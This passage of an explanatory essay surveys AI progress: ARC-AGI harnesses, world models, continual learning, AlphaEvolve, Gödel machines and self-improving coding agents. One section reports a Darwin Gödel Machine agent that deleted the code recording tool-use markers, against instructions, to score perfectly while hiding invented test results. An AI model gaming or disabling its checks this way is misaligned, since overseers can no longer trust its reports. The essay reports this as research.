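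The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, it replaces the record with a summary, a step called compaction. OpenAI had already tried these two changes on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it produced a sixth as much output. The weights were the same in both tests, so neither better training nor a new architecture can explain the difference.

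This also casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, researchers wrote a correct strategy for each public game and used AI programs to compare the models' reasoning with it. The study covered 160 runs and traced scores below 1% to three recurring mistakes, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Some of those may have been reasoning errors, but OpenAI found that much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion came from having to work out the game again at every move.

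The standard harness tests how models compare under identical conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future system with general intelligence should succeed under them. The Provider Adapter tests what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter score seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago. But it is a mistake to compare one model's Provider Adapter score with another's standard score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although the like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%.

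Memory mattered more than extra reasoning for Astra. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness.

### Whether Astra learns more efficiently than people

In the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is good evidence that it learns the rules of an unfamiliar game efficiently once the game begins.

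It doesn't settle the matter on Chollet's definition, however, because that definition counts training as experience. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many similar games Astra was trained on, if any. The system that won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition with 24% was trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles, and Chollet had warned about skill gained from this kind of heavy training.

The human baseline is also modest. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for experience or ability at puzzles. Doing better than the median of this group doesn't show that Astra is superhuman at these games in the sense used for chess and Go, where the word means doing better than the best people.

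### What changed inside the systems

Results on the first test suggest that larger base models weren't enough. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o, the product of a much larger effort, scored only about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a test version of o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on most of the public practice puzzles, which may have helped, but the main change was reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Nat McAleese, then a researcher at OpenAI, described o3's predecessor o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and said o3 came from doing more of it.

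The companies have disclosed less about the latest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model do what people intend), but doesn't say which of these produced the rise on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's improvement either. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that it came from specially prepared training data and reinforcement learning, but this is a guess. Neither company has published its model's architecture, so we can't rule out an important change to it.

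Systems with public designs are therefore more informative. DeepSeek publishes its models, which build on the transformer, the usual architecture for language models. Its V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October 2026, so that test doesn't seem to require abandoning the transformer. The same model scored only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. But in ARC Prize's 2026 competition, where entries must run offline and the winners release their code, the team Tufa Labs scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. The winner on ARC-AGI-2, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, scored 91.25% with open-source AI, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

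Much of the recent progress comes from software around the model. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report, describes the "refinement loop" as the main development of 2025. For a grid puzzle, a model might write a program to turn each example's input grid into its output grid, run it, see where it fails, and revise it. Because the examples include the correct outputs, the model can check its progress without human feedback.

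Something similar works for games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several agents that scored between 99% and 100% on the public games in July 2026, weeks before Astra came out. One, baseline1, writes a Python simulation of the game, checks it, and then uses it to plan moves. Its developer could study the public games in advance, so its score is weaker evidence than a score on hidden games would be.

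Reinforcement learning changes the network's weights, longer reasoning lets the same network take more steps, and a harness doesn't change the network at all. None of these is a new architecture in the sense of a new fixed design for the network. But if we count the harness as part of the system, the system's design has changed a great deal.

### LeCun on world models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, still maintained in September 2026 that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks intelligence needs a world model, which predicts what will happen next and how an action would change it. A system with such a model can plan by simulating different actions and choosing the one with the best predicted result.

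LeCun argues that text contains too little about the physical world to teach this. By one of his estimates, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about $10^{14}$ bytes through the eyes. That is roughly as much data as a large language model gets from its training text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. One objection is that children who are blind from birth still develop normal intelligence with far less data. LeCun can reply that touch and hearing also teach them about the world, but then the number of bytes can't be what matters most.

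Predicting video pixel by pixel doesn't work well, he says, because most details are unpredictable or unimportant. A driverless car needs to predict where a cyclist will go, not how each leaf on a tree will move. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he therefore proposed predicting a summary of the future. In a simple version, training tries to reduce the error

$$\left\lVert\, P\big(E(x),\,a\big) - E(y)\,\right\rVert$$

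where $x$ is the present scene, $a$ is an action and $y$ is the scene that follows. $E$ is a network that summarises a scene, and $P$ is a network that predicts the next summary. The system could cheat by giving every scene the same summary, since its predictions would then always be right, so the training method has to prevent this.

Meta tested the idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a model trained on over a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. The model could then plan movements for arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it succeeded in about 65–80% of attempts to pick up an object and put it somewhere else. This is impressive for so little robot data, but it is a long way from human-level intelligence.

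Astra's results challenge LeCun's position. Its notes during games listed objects, their positions and the rules for how they affected one another. In one experiment that let it run its own code, it also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. That looks like a world model, even if nobody built one into the architecture. LeCun could reply that a small grid with exact rules is easy to put into symbols, but a kitchen is not. ARC Prize itself points out that its games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world.

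### Silver and Sutton on learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", have a different objection. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that a system that learns mostly from human data can't discover what people don't yet know. They want agents that do the following:

- Learn over months or years, as people do, instead of starting afresh with each conversation.
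- Act in the world through software, sensors and machines, as well as through conversation.
- Take their rewards from measured results. If people rate a cake recipe by reading it, the agent learns to write recipes that look good. If people eat the cake, it learns to write recipes that taste good.
- Develop their own ways of reasoning, which needn't resemble human thought.

Their example of what experience adds is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then produced about 100 million more by practising with a program that checks proofs.

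This is mostly a proposal about where training data should come from, so a system could follow it without a new architecture. Reasoning models already follow part of it, because they learn from whether their answers pass a check. The proposal is harder to follow for tasks that have no quick check. An agent meant to help somebody stay healthy for forty years can't wait that long for its reward, and if it relies on a substitute such as heart rate, it may improve heart rate and neglect the person's health.

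### The argument that frozen models can't keep learning

The ARC-AGI results also don't show continual learning. Astra can work out the rules of a game while it plays, but its weights don't change, so unless somebody saves its notes, it will have to work out the rules again next time.

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that this is a large part of why language models are hard to use as employees. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by letting a pupil try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and giving written advice to the next pupil, who has never played either. No pupil gets to practise, however good the advice becomes. A human worker is valuable partly because she remembers past mistakes and improves in ways she couldn't write down.

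*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) extends the complaint. It accepts that larger models cover more tasks, but argues that people still have to adapt them through prompts and further training, and that no model changes its own structure to suit a problem. For example, a transformer remains a transformer even when a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) would suit the problem better.

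That is true of the network, but it matters less when the network can write and run programs, because it can use a decision tree without becoming one. In the experiment where Astra could run code, it built separate solvers for the maze, combat and patrols in the maze game. This argument doesn't cover skills that are hard to write down, such as those in Patel's example.

### Extending a paradigm or replacing it

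Genewein and colleagues distinguish between evolving the current AI paradigm and replacing it. In the current paradigm, developers train a large transformer and then freeze it. Evolving the paradigm means adding missing parts, such as continual learning, better memory and training for decisions in interactive environments. Paradigm shifts are more drastic changes, such as completely new architectures or training procedures, analogue computers, or pretraining based on reinforcement learning.

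On this classification, someone can accept Patel's complaint about frozen models and still think the present design is a good starting point. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took roughly this view in an interview with Patel in February 2026. He suggested that models may gain most of the needed ability by learning within very long contexts (the text a model can process at one time), and that developers may well solve continual learning soon anyway. A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. A person could learn a lot about a new job from that much reading, but less than from a year of doing the job.

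The distinction between paradigm shifts and evolutions is not entirely clear. Genewein and colleagues list explicit world models among the possible paradigm shifts, but discuss reliable internal world models as an evolution. They also define evolutions partly as topics that many researchers already study with the largest models, so a radical idea could become an evolution just by becoming popular.

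Developers have little reason to replace a whole design while adding parts to it keeps raising scores. Genewein and colleagues expect paradigm shifts to come mainly when such additions stop working. The ARC-AGI record so far fits extending the existing design better than replacing it, since developers added reinforcement learning first and better memory later, although an undisclosed change to the architecture could alter this conclusion.

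### Models that change their weights after release

Developers can already let a released model keep learning in limited ways. For the first ARC test, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues (2024) used test-time training, which changes the weights separately for each puzzle:

1. Leave out one of the puzzle's example pairs and treat it as a practice question, with the other pairs as examples.
2. Make more practice questions by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids.
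3. Train the model briefly on these questions.
4. Let it solve the real puzzle, then restore the original weights.

With this method, a model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of a public set of puzzles, and in some tests it did up to six times better than the same model without the extra training. The model learns while it works on a puzzle, but step 4 discards what it learned, so nothing accumulates from one puzzle to the next.

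In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025) tried to make such changes last. Their model reads a passage, writes its own study notes, and then trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards notes that lead to better answers when the model can no longer see the passage. The model answered 47.0% of questions about a passage correctly, against 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages, it gradually got worse at answering questions about earlier ones, which is the forgetting problem that Erden describes.

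Jessy Lin and colleagues reduced forgetting in another 2025 experiment. They used a model with a large bank of memory slots and, when teaching it new facts, changed only the slots the model used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. Its score on a test of older knowledge fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training on the same facts and 71% after a popular method that trains a small set of added weights.

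These results suggest that engineers can make gradual progress on continual learning, but they still fall far short of Patel's good employee. Remembering a few thousand facts is much easier than getting better at a job for years. A model that changes after release also needs new safety tests, because its developer tested an earlier version.

### Small and unusual designs

The ARC-AGI tests have attracted designs that differ much more from a large language model. The Tiny Recursive Model has about 7 million weights, a tiny fraction of a large language model's. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working numbers, and repeatedly applies the same small network to both. ARC Prize reports that it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which trains only on the puzzle it is solving, scored 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

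In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that searches for short sets of rules that reproduce the examples, without using a neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. When they combined it with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, the two together scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. Faisal reports that a newer model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the same leaderboard.

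The company Inception offers a less radical alternative. Its Mercury models produce text by diffusion, which means they start with a rough version of a whole passage and refine many words at once, instead of writing one word after another. Mercury 3 Preview scored 61.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in October 2026, but only 0.17% on ARC-AGI-3.

The small systems show that a machine can solve some of these puzzles without training on internet text, which supports Chollet's view that reasoning can be separated from stored knowledge. But most of them can only solve this kind of puzzle, and even on these puzzles none performs nearly as well as the best language models. They are evidence that other designs could cost much less, but they don't yet show that machines need a different design to surpass people.

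### How predictions of failure have fared

In a January 2022 interview, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because nobody bothers to write it down. Within about a year, language models could correctly answer questions about such situations. Their answers refute the prediction as LeCun stated it, though they don't prove that the models understand tables as people do.

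He has also argued that models that write one token at a time will inevitably drift into error, because a small chance of error at each token compounds over a long answer, as it does over the steps of a proof. With an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. Reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens and still get the right answer. The argument assumes that mistakes can never be repaired, but these models can notice a wrong step and go back.

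Chollet's predictions about particular models have been more accurate. After o3 did so well on the first test in December 2024, he expected it to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and the released version scored 3.0%. ARC Prize's longer-term prediction was less accurate. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it expected that models able to solve the games would still need many more actions than people, but Astra's results contradicted this within six months.

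In December 2025, ARC Prize ranked reasoning systems alongside the invention of language models in importance, but still held that artificial general intelligence would need more new ideas. High scores on its own tests don't refute this broader view, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The tests also can't settle the argument about continual learning, because each game is short and a model doesn't have to remember it the next day.

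Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to create new ideas. Writing a program that recognises a good idea nobody has had before is much harder than writing one that counts the moves in a game.

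## Programs that improve by variation and selection

Once somebody has written a program that scores results, evolutionary search can look for better results by making variants and building on the best. Researchers have experimented with this method since the 1960s, but a random change to a program usually breaks it. Language models propose much more sensible changes, which has made the method far more useful.

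### How AlphaEvolve works

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves computer code by variation and selection. For example, a user might want to fit 26 non-overlapping circles in a square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible.

1. The user supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes an evaluator. Here it would run a program, check that no circles overlap, and add up the radii.
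2. The system keeps a store of programs with their scores. It picks one as the parent and a few others as inspiration.
3. A language model reads these programs, their scores and the user's instructions, and proposes specific edits to the parent. The original version used two Gemini models, a fast one for many ideas and a stronger one for occasional better ones.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program. Easy tests can come first, so that a faulty program wastes little time.
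5. Promising programs go into the store, and the loop repeats.

If the store kept only the highest scorers, it would soon fill up with near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two ways to keep it varied. One is to use islands, which are separate populations that exchange programs only occasionally. The other, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one, even if all the short ones score worse than the long ones.

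This is closer to breeding than to natural mutation, because the language model receives the scores and can base its changes on them. Turing expected the experimenter improving his child machine to have the same advantage. The language model's own weights do not change during this process.

AlphaEvolve's forerunner was FunSearch, another DeepMind system, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024. One of its programs found 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of suggestions from a small language model, and didn't benefit from a larger one. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of suggestions, and improves with a better language model.

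### What AlphaEvolve has found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes 8 multiplications of single numbers, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers.

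The saving grows when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. For matrices with $4^k$ rows, the new method takes $48^k$ multiplications and Strassen's takes $49^k$. With about a million rows ($k = 10$), the new method takes about 19% fewer multiplications.

Anyone can check the method by multiplying out its formulas. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic soon published a version that doesn't need complex numbers. AlphaEvolve set a record, but a fairly narrow one. Older methods take only 46 multiplications, but they assume that $a \times b$ always equals $b \times a$. This isn't true when $a$ and $b$ are blocks of a larger matrix, so those methods don't extend to larger matrices in the same way. For enormous matrices, mathematicians already had methods that are better in theory, though nobody uses them in practice.

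Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some improvements were tiny, such as showing that in 11 dimensions 593 spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source counterpart, reports results at least as good as AlphaEvolve's on 5 of 9 test problems, so the approach doesn't depend on Google's own software.

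Google also uses AlphaEvolve on its own computers. According to the company's 2025 figures, a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and AlphaEvolve also made one step in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by about 1%. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this is a very small case of an AI system speeding up the making of its own successor. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a later progress report, adds a 20% cut in the extra data that one of Google's databases writes to storage, and a circuit that went into the company's next generation of AI chips. Outsiders can't verify these savings the way they can verify a multiplication method.

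AlphaEvolve is superhuman in the narrow sense on some of these problems, but people supplied each problem and its evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts used the system, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and scores the evaluator needed to guide it to valid solutions. Users often don't realise that a rule is missing until a program has exploited the gap.

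### Learning rules and architectures found by machine

Search could also improve the methods AI systems use to learn. People wrote AlphaZero's learning rule, for example, and a machine might find a better one.

*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), by Junhyuk Oh, Greg Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes DiscoRL, a system that pairs an agent's network with a second one called a meta-network. The meta-network takes in the agent's actions, predictions and rewards, and produces targets for its predictions and choices. Many agents learn many games from these targets, and a training program then adjusts the meta-network so that agents that learn from it earn more reward.

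The rule they discovered on 57 Atari video games outperformed the leading human-designed rules on those games, and it also worked well on games not used to discover it. A version discovered with 103 games and simulated worlds was even more general. The team released its code, so others can test the rule.

DiscoRL counts against the view that only evolution can improve a learning method. It makes calculated corrections to one meta-network, as ordinary training does, rather than selecting among competing rules. People still designed the meta-network and chose the games, which have built-in scores.

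The evidence on architectures is weaker. In 2018 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google evolved an image-recognition network that slightly outperformed the best human designs, but the search could only combine parts that people had chosen. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that choosing designs at random from a similar set of options did about as well as some leading search methods, which suggests that much of the success came from the options people had provided.

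Something similar happened with the Evolved Transformer, a 2019 variant of the transformer architecture used in language models. Another Google team, Sharan Narang and colleagues, tested it in 2021 alongside many other proposed changes to the transformer and found that most made no meaningful difference under the same conditions. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, published in 2025 by a group led by Chinese researchers, reports that AI agents ran 1,773 experiments and produced 106 designs that the group called state of the art. The models were small, and advantages at that size often disappear in larger models. As far as outsiders can tell, no architecture found by search has replaced the transformer in leading models.

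### A machine that changes itself only with proof

In all these cases, the search program stays the same while it improves something else. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that could rewrite every part of itself, including the part that searches for improvements. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose theorem Lucas and Penrose used to argue against machine minds.

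The machine starts with a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own program, what it knows about its environment, and its goal, which is a quantity called utility. While one part of the program gets on with the machine's ordinary work, another part searches for proofs. The machine switches to a new program $p'$ only after it has proved that

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\text{utility} \mid \text{switch to } p' \text{ now}\,] \;>\; \mathbb{E}[\,\text{utility} \mid \text{keep searching}\,]$$

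where $\mathbb{E}$ means the expected value. The right-hand side includes the chance of finding an even better program later, so the machine won't accept a small improvement if waiting is worth more. If its axioms are true, no change it makes can be a mistake by its own standard, at least on average.

Nobody has built such a machine in full, because useful proofs of this kind are hard to get. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming assistant that might benefit from a new tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how the assistant's language model was trained and what else is in its instructions, so a tool that helps one assistant can hinder another. No known axioms would let the machine prove whether the tool would help. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, there may also be useful changes that the machine can never prove useful.

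### Testing in place of proof

Zhang and colleagues dropped the Gödel machine's proof requirement but kept as much of the rest of the idea as they could. Their Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change, tests it, and keeps the result, in a process much like evolution.

It works on coding agents. A coding agent is a language model together with ordinary code that lets the model read files, run commands and edit programs. This surrounding code is itself a program, so a coding agent can edit its own. The experiment began with one simple agent and repeated the following steps 80 times:

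1. Pick a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Higher scores make an agent more likely to be picked, and having many working offspring makes it less likely.
2. The parent reads the record of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks, proposes one improvement, and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. Test the new agent. If it can still edit code, it goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

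A rough illustration of the first step is to divide each agent's score by one plus its number of offspring. An agent that scores 40% and has four offspring gets 8, while one that scores 30% and has none gets 30. The weaker agent is then nearly four times as likely to be the next parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran their system on two sets of tasks: SWE-bench, which has real problems from Python software, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system that lacked one of its main components.

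| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last two rows show that self-modification helped, and suggest that keeping a varied population helped more. When the starting agent made all the changes, so that improved agents never got to improve others, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Without the archive, it hardly rose. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, so a system that dropped every agent scoring below its parent would have lost that line.

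The Polyglot scores in the table come from 50 tasks. On the full set, the starting agent scored about the same, 14.2%, but the best evolved agent scored 30.7% instead of 38%. Part of its apparent gain was probably luck or a fit to those 50 tasks.

The improvements were also less general than Zhang and colleagues suggest. With the more advanced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5% on that benchmark, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the evolved agent raised the model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

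The changes were ones a good programmer might have made. For instance, the agents gained a tool that replaces one piece of text instead of rewriting a whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best. The resulting agent performed about as well as the best independently checked, human-designed open-source agent, but worse than the leading commercial ones.

### A perfect score for the wrong reason

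In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to remove a fault through evolution. Their language model sometimes wrote that it had run a program's tests, and invented the results, when it had not run them. To detect this, they made the agent's code record a marker whenever the model really used a tool. If the model's own text contained the marker, the model was only imitating tool use.

One evolved agent scored 1.67 out of 2 on this test without cheating. Another got a perfect 2 after only two changes by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The test could then no longer detect the false reports. This happened even though Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents. They found that such cheating was more common when the scoring code wasn't hidden.

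A program can evolve to disable the check that detects a fault instead of fixing the fault, without any agent intending it. Selection favours whatever raises the score, and disabling the check can be easier.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter its tasks, its selection process (including the rule for picking parents), or, most importantly, the language model that does most of its agents' reasoning. Over 80 rounds, it improved only the code around this fixed model. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent could in principle rewrite a training program and produce a new model, but they left this out because it would take so much computation.

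### The successors of 2026

In later systems, more of the process can change. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), by Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, describes several of these systems along with its own.

The Huxley–Gödel Machine chooses parents by the success of their whole family, on the reasoning that an agent's own score is a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. If an agent and all its descendants together pass $S$ tests and fail $F$, its value as a parent is

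$$\frac{S}{S+F}$$

Suppose agent A passes 60 of 100 tests and its descendants pass 100 of 300, while agent B passes 50 of 100 and its descendants pass 210 of 300. A scores higher on its own, but the search favors B because the combined pass rate of an agent and its descendants is 65% for B and 40% for A.

HyperAgents, from a group that includes two members of the Darwin Gödel Machine team, also makes the procedure for proposing changes editable, and applies it to tasks other than programming. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar arrangement to evolve optimisers, programs that look for the best settings of many numbers. One agent edits the optimiser, while a second edits both agents' instructions, including its own. The paper reports that the evolved optimisers did better than human-designed ones on three kinds of problem. Live-SWE-agent, described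 in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), adds to its own tools while working on a problem, so it can change without a new generation.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves agents that do a task, such as writing proofs, alongside agents that judge the results. It is named after the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, that a species has to keep adapting because its competitors do.

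If the standard changed constantly, scores from different times would not be comparable. The search therefore runs in periods, and one judge marks all the work within each period. Meanwhile, rival judges take a separate test, in which they mark work that people or reliable programs have already marked. At the end of the period, the best rival replaces the current judge if it did better on this test, and the system deletes every score that depended on the old judge.

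The separate test limits how far the standard can drift. Let $Q$ be a judge's true accuracy on the fixed examples, and suppose that every measured accuracy is within $\eta$ of the true one. Then

$$Q(\text{new judge}) \;\geq\; Q(\text{old judge}) - 2\eta$$

With measurements accurate to 2 percentage points, a replacement can be at most 4 points worse than the judge it replaces.

On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the evolved agent solved 82.1% of tasks it had not seen during the search, using GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. An agent produced by a search with a fixed evaluator solved 75.0%, and Astra in a simple standard agent solved 68.8% at the same setting. The percentages are consistent with 112 attempts per agent. In that case, the evolved agent solved only eight more than the agent from the fixed-evaluator search, and some of that lead could be chance.

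Programming has tests that check the answer, so the more interesting results are in areas without such tests. Iacob and colleagues evolved agents that write scientific papers, and a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers, compared with 21.8% for the search with a fixed evaluator. No human reviewed the papers. One of the four AI reviewers accepted only 5%, so whether the papers count as better depends a lot on the reviewer.

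The results for mathematical proofs are less impressive. The best evolved agent averaged 4.33 marks out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. But one of the three graders came from the same evolutionary search. Without that grader, the evolved agent averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08. The evolved agent also earned full marks slightly less often.

Changing the evaluator helped correct a bias. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds about equally often but was somewhat less accurate on the human-written papers.

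Even here, the judges evolve against a fixed standard, because human marks or tests that people wrote decide which judge takes over. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that this alone may limit how good the judges can become. The language models' weights also stay fixed.

### Whether superhuman intelligence has to be open-ended

Most of these systems eventually stop improving, whereas natural evolution has kept producing new kinds of organisms for billions of years. Some researchers think a superhuman machine needs a similar ability.

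Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define this ability in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system produces a series of things, such as designs, theorems or strategies, and an observer studies them in order and tries to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting item $T$ after studying the first $t$ items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

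Novelty means that something less predictable always lies ahead:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Learnability means that studying more of the series always makes a given later item easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A television that shows random static fails the first condition, because the observer soon learns that every picture is random, and later pictures are no less predictable than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because the observer can't use the earlier channels to predict the next one. A system that designs aircraft could meet both conditions for an engineering student. Its designs wouldn't be learnable for a mouse, or novel to an alien who knew everything about aircraft.

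AlphaGo counts as open-ended by this definition, though only within Go, because during training it kept finding strategies that surprised professional players and that they could learn from. AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, was open-ended for about a month, after which new abilities became rare. A language model trained on a fixed collection of text isn't open-ended for anyone who can model that collection, since its output will eventually stop surprising them.

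From this, Hughes and colleagues argue that larger models and more text won't be enough. A superhuman system has to make discoveries, and nobody can collect the data for those in advance. It will have to propose ideas, test them, and learn from the results, as scientists do.

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who also co-led the Darwin Gödel Machine project, had proposed a more ambitious version in 2019. He suggested that the fastest route to general AI might be an "AI-generating algorithm", which would search for architectures, search for learning rules, and keep inventing new tasks for its learners. DiscoRL is a step towards searching for learning rules, and POET, which Clune worked on, is a step towards inventing tasks. POET evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated walkers that cross them, and sometimes moves a walker to a different course. Some walkers eventually crossed courses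 that the researchers couldn't train a walker to cross directly, using skills learned on courses that looked unrelated. Clune was encouraged that evolution had produced humans, though repeating it in full would take far too much computation.

Hughes and colleagues argue convincingly about discovery, but they go too far in calling open-endedness "essential" for superhuman intelligence. One difficulty is that a system counts as open-ended only if its observer can learn from what it produces. Suppose a machine produces correct proofs and working medicines that no human can understand, however long they study. It would not be open-ended for human observers, but it would surely have surpassed us. Hughes and colleagues want people to be able to understand a superhuman system, partly for safety. That is a good reason to build open-ended systems, but it doesn't show that every superhuman system must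 be open-ended.

The argument also doesn't rule out a model with fixed weights. Hughes and colleagues grant that such a model might combine ideas in an open-ended way within its context if something outside it can check the results. The recent mathematical proofs seem to have been produced this way. The store of tested results, rather than the model, may therefore be what has to keep growing.

### Selection is only as good as its evaluator

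Any system of this kind needs a test for which results to keep, and it tends to produce whatever that test rewards. The agent that disabled its markers is the clearest example. Novikov and colleagues restricted AlphaEvolve to problems that a program can score, which excludes any that require a person to do experiments by hand.

Natural selection had an evaluator, in a sense, which was the number of descendants an animal left. An animal couldn't cheat this test, because the only way to score well was to actually leave more descendants. But the test didn't measure intelligence, and most lineages did very well without much of it. Engineers want something more specific, so they need a substitute measure, which a program can satisfy without doing what they wanted.

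Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that current AI searches very well within a set of concepts and a standard of success that people have supplied, but that major advances often change both. They divide the difficulty of making such advances into a vocabulary gap (inventing new concepts) and a verifier gap (knowing which ones to keep).

They give a test for a useful concept. Let $L(\pi)$ be the length of its definition, and let $L_{\text{old}}(f)$ and $L_{\text{new}}(f)$ be the lengths of the shortest solutions that a system can find to a problem $f$ without and with the concept. The concept has to repay its cost over a whole family of problems $F$:

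$$L(\pi) + \sum_{f\in F} L_{\text{new}}(f) \;<\; \sum_{f\in F} L_{\text{old}}(f)$$

If ten problems take 100 lines each, and a 50-line definition cuts each solution to 60 lines, the total falls from 1,000 lines to 650, including the definition. The concept must also let the system solve some problems it couldn't previously solve with the same amount of searching.

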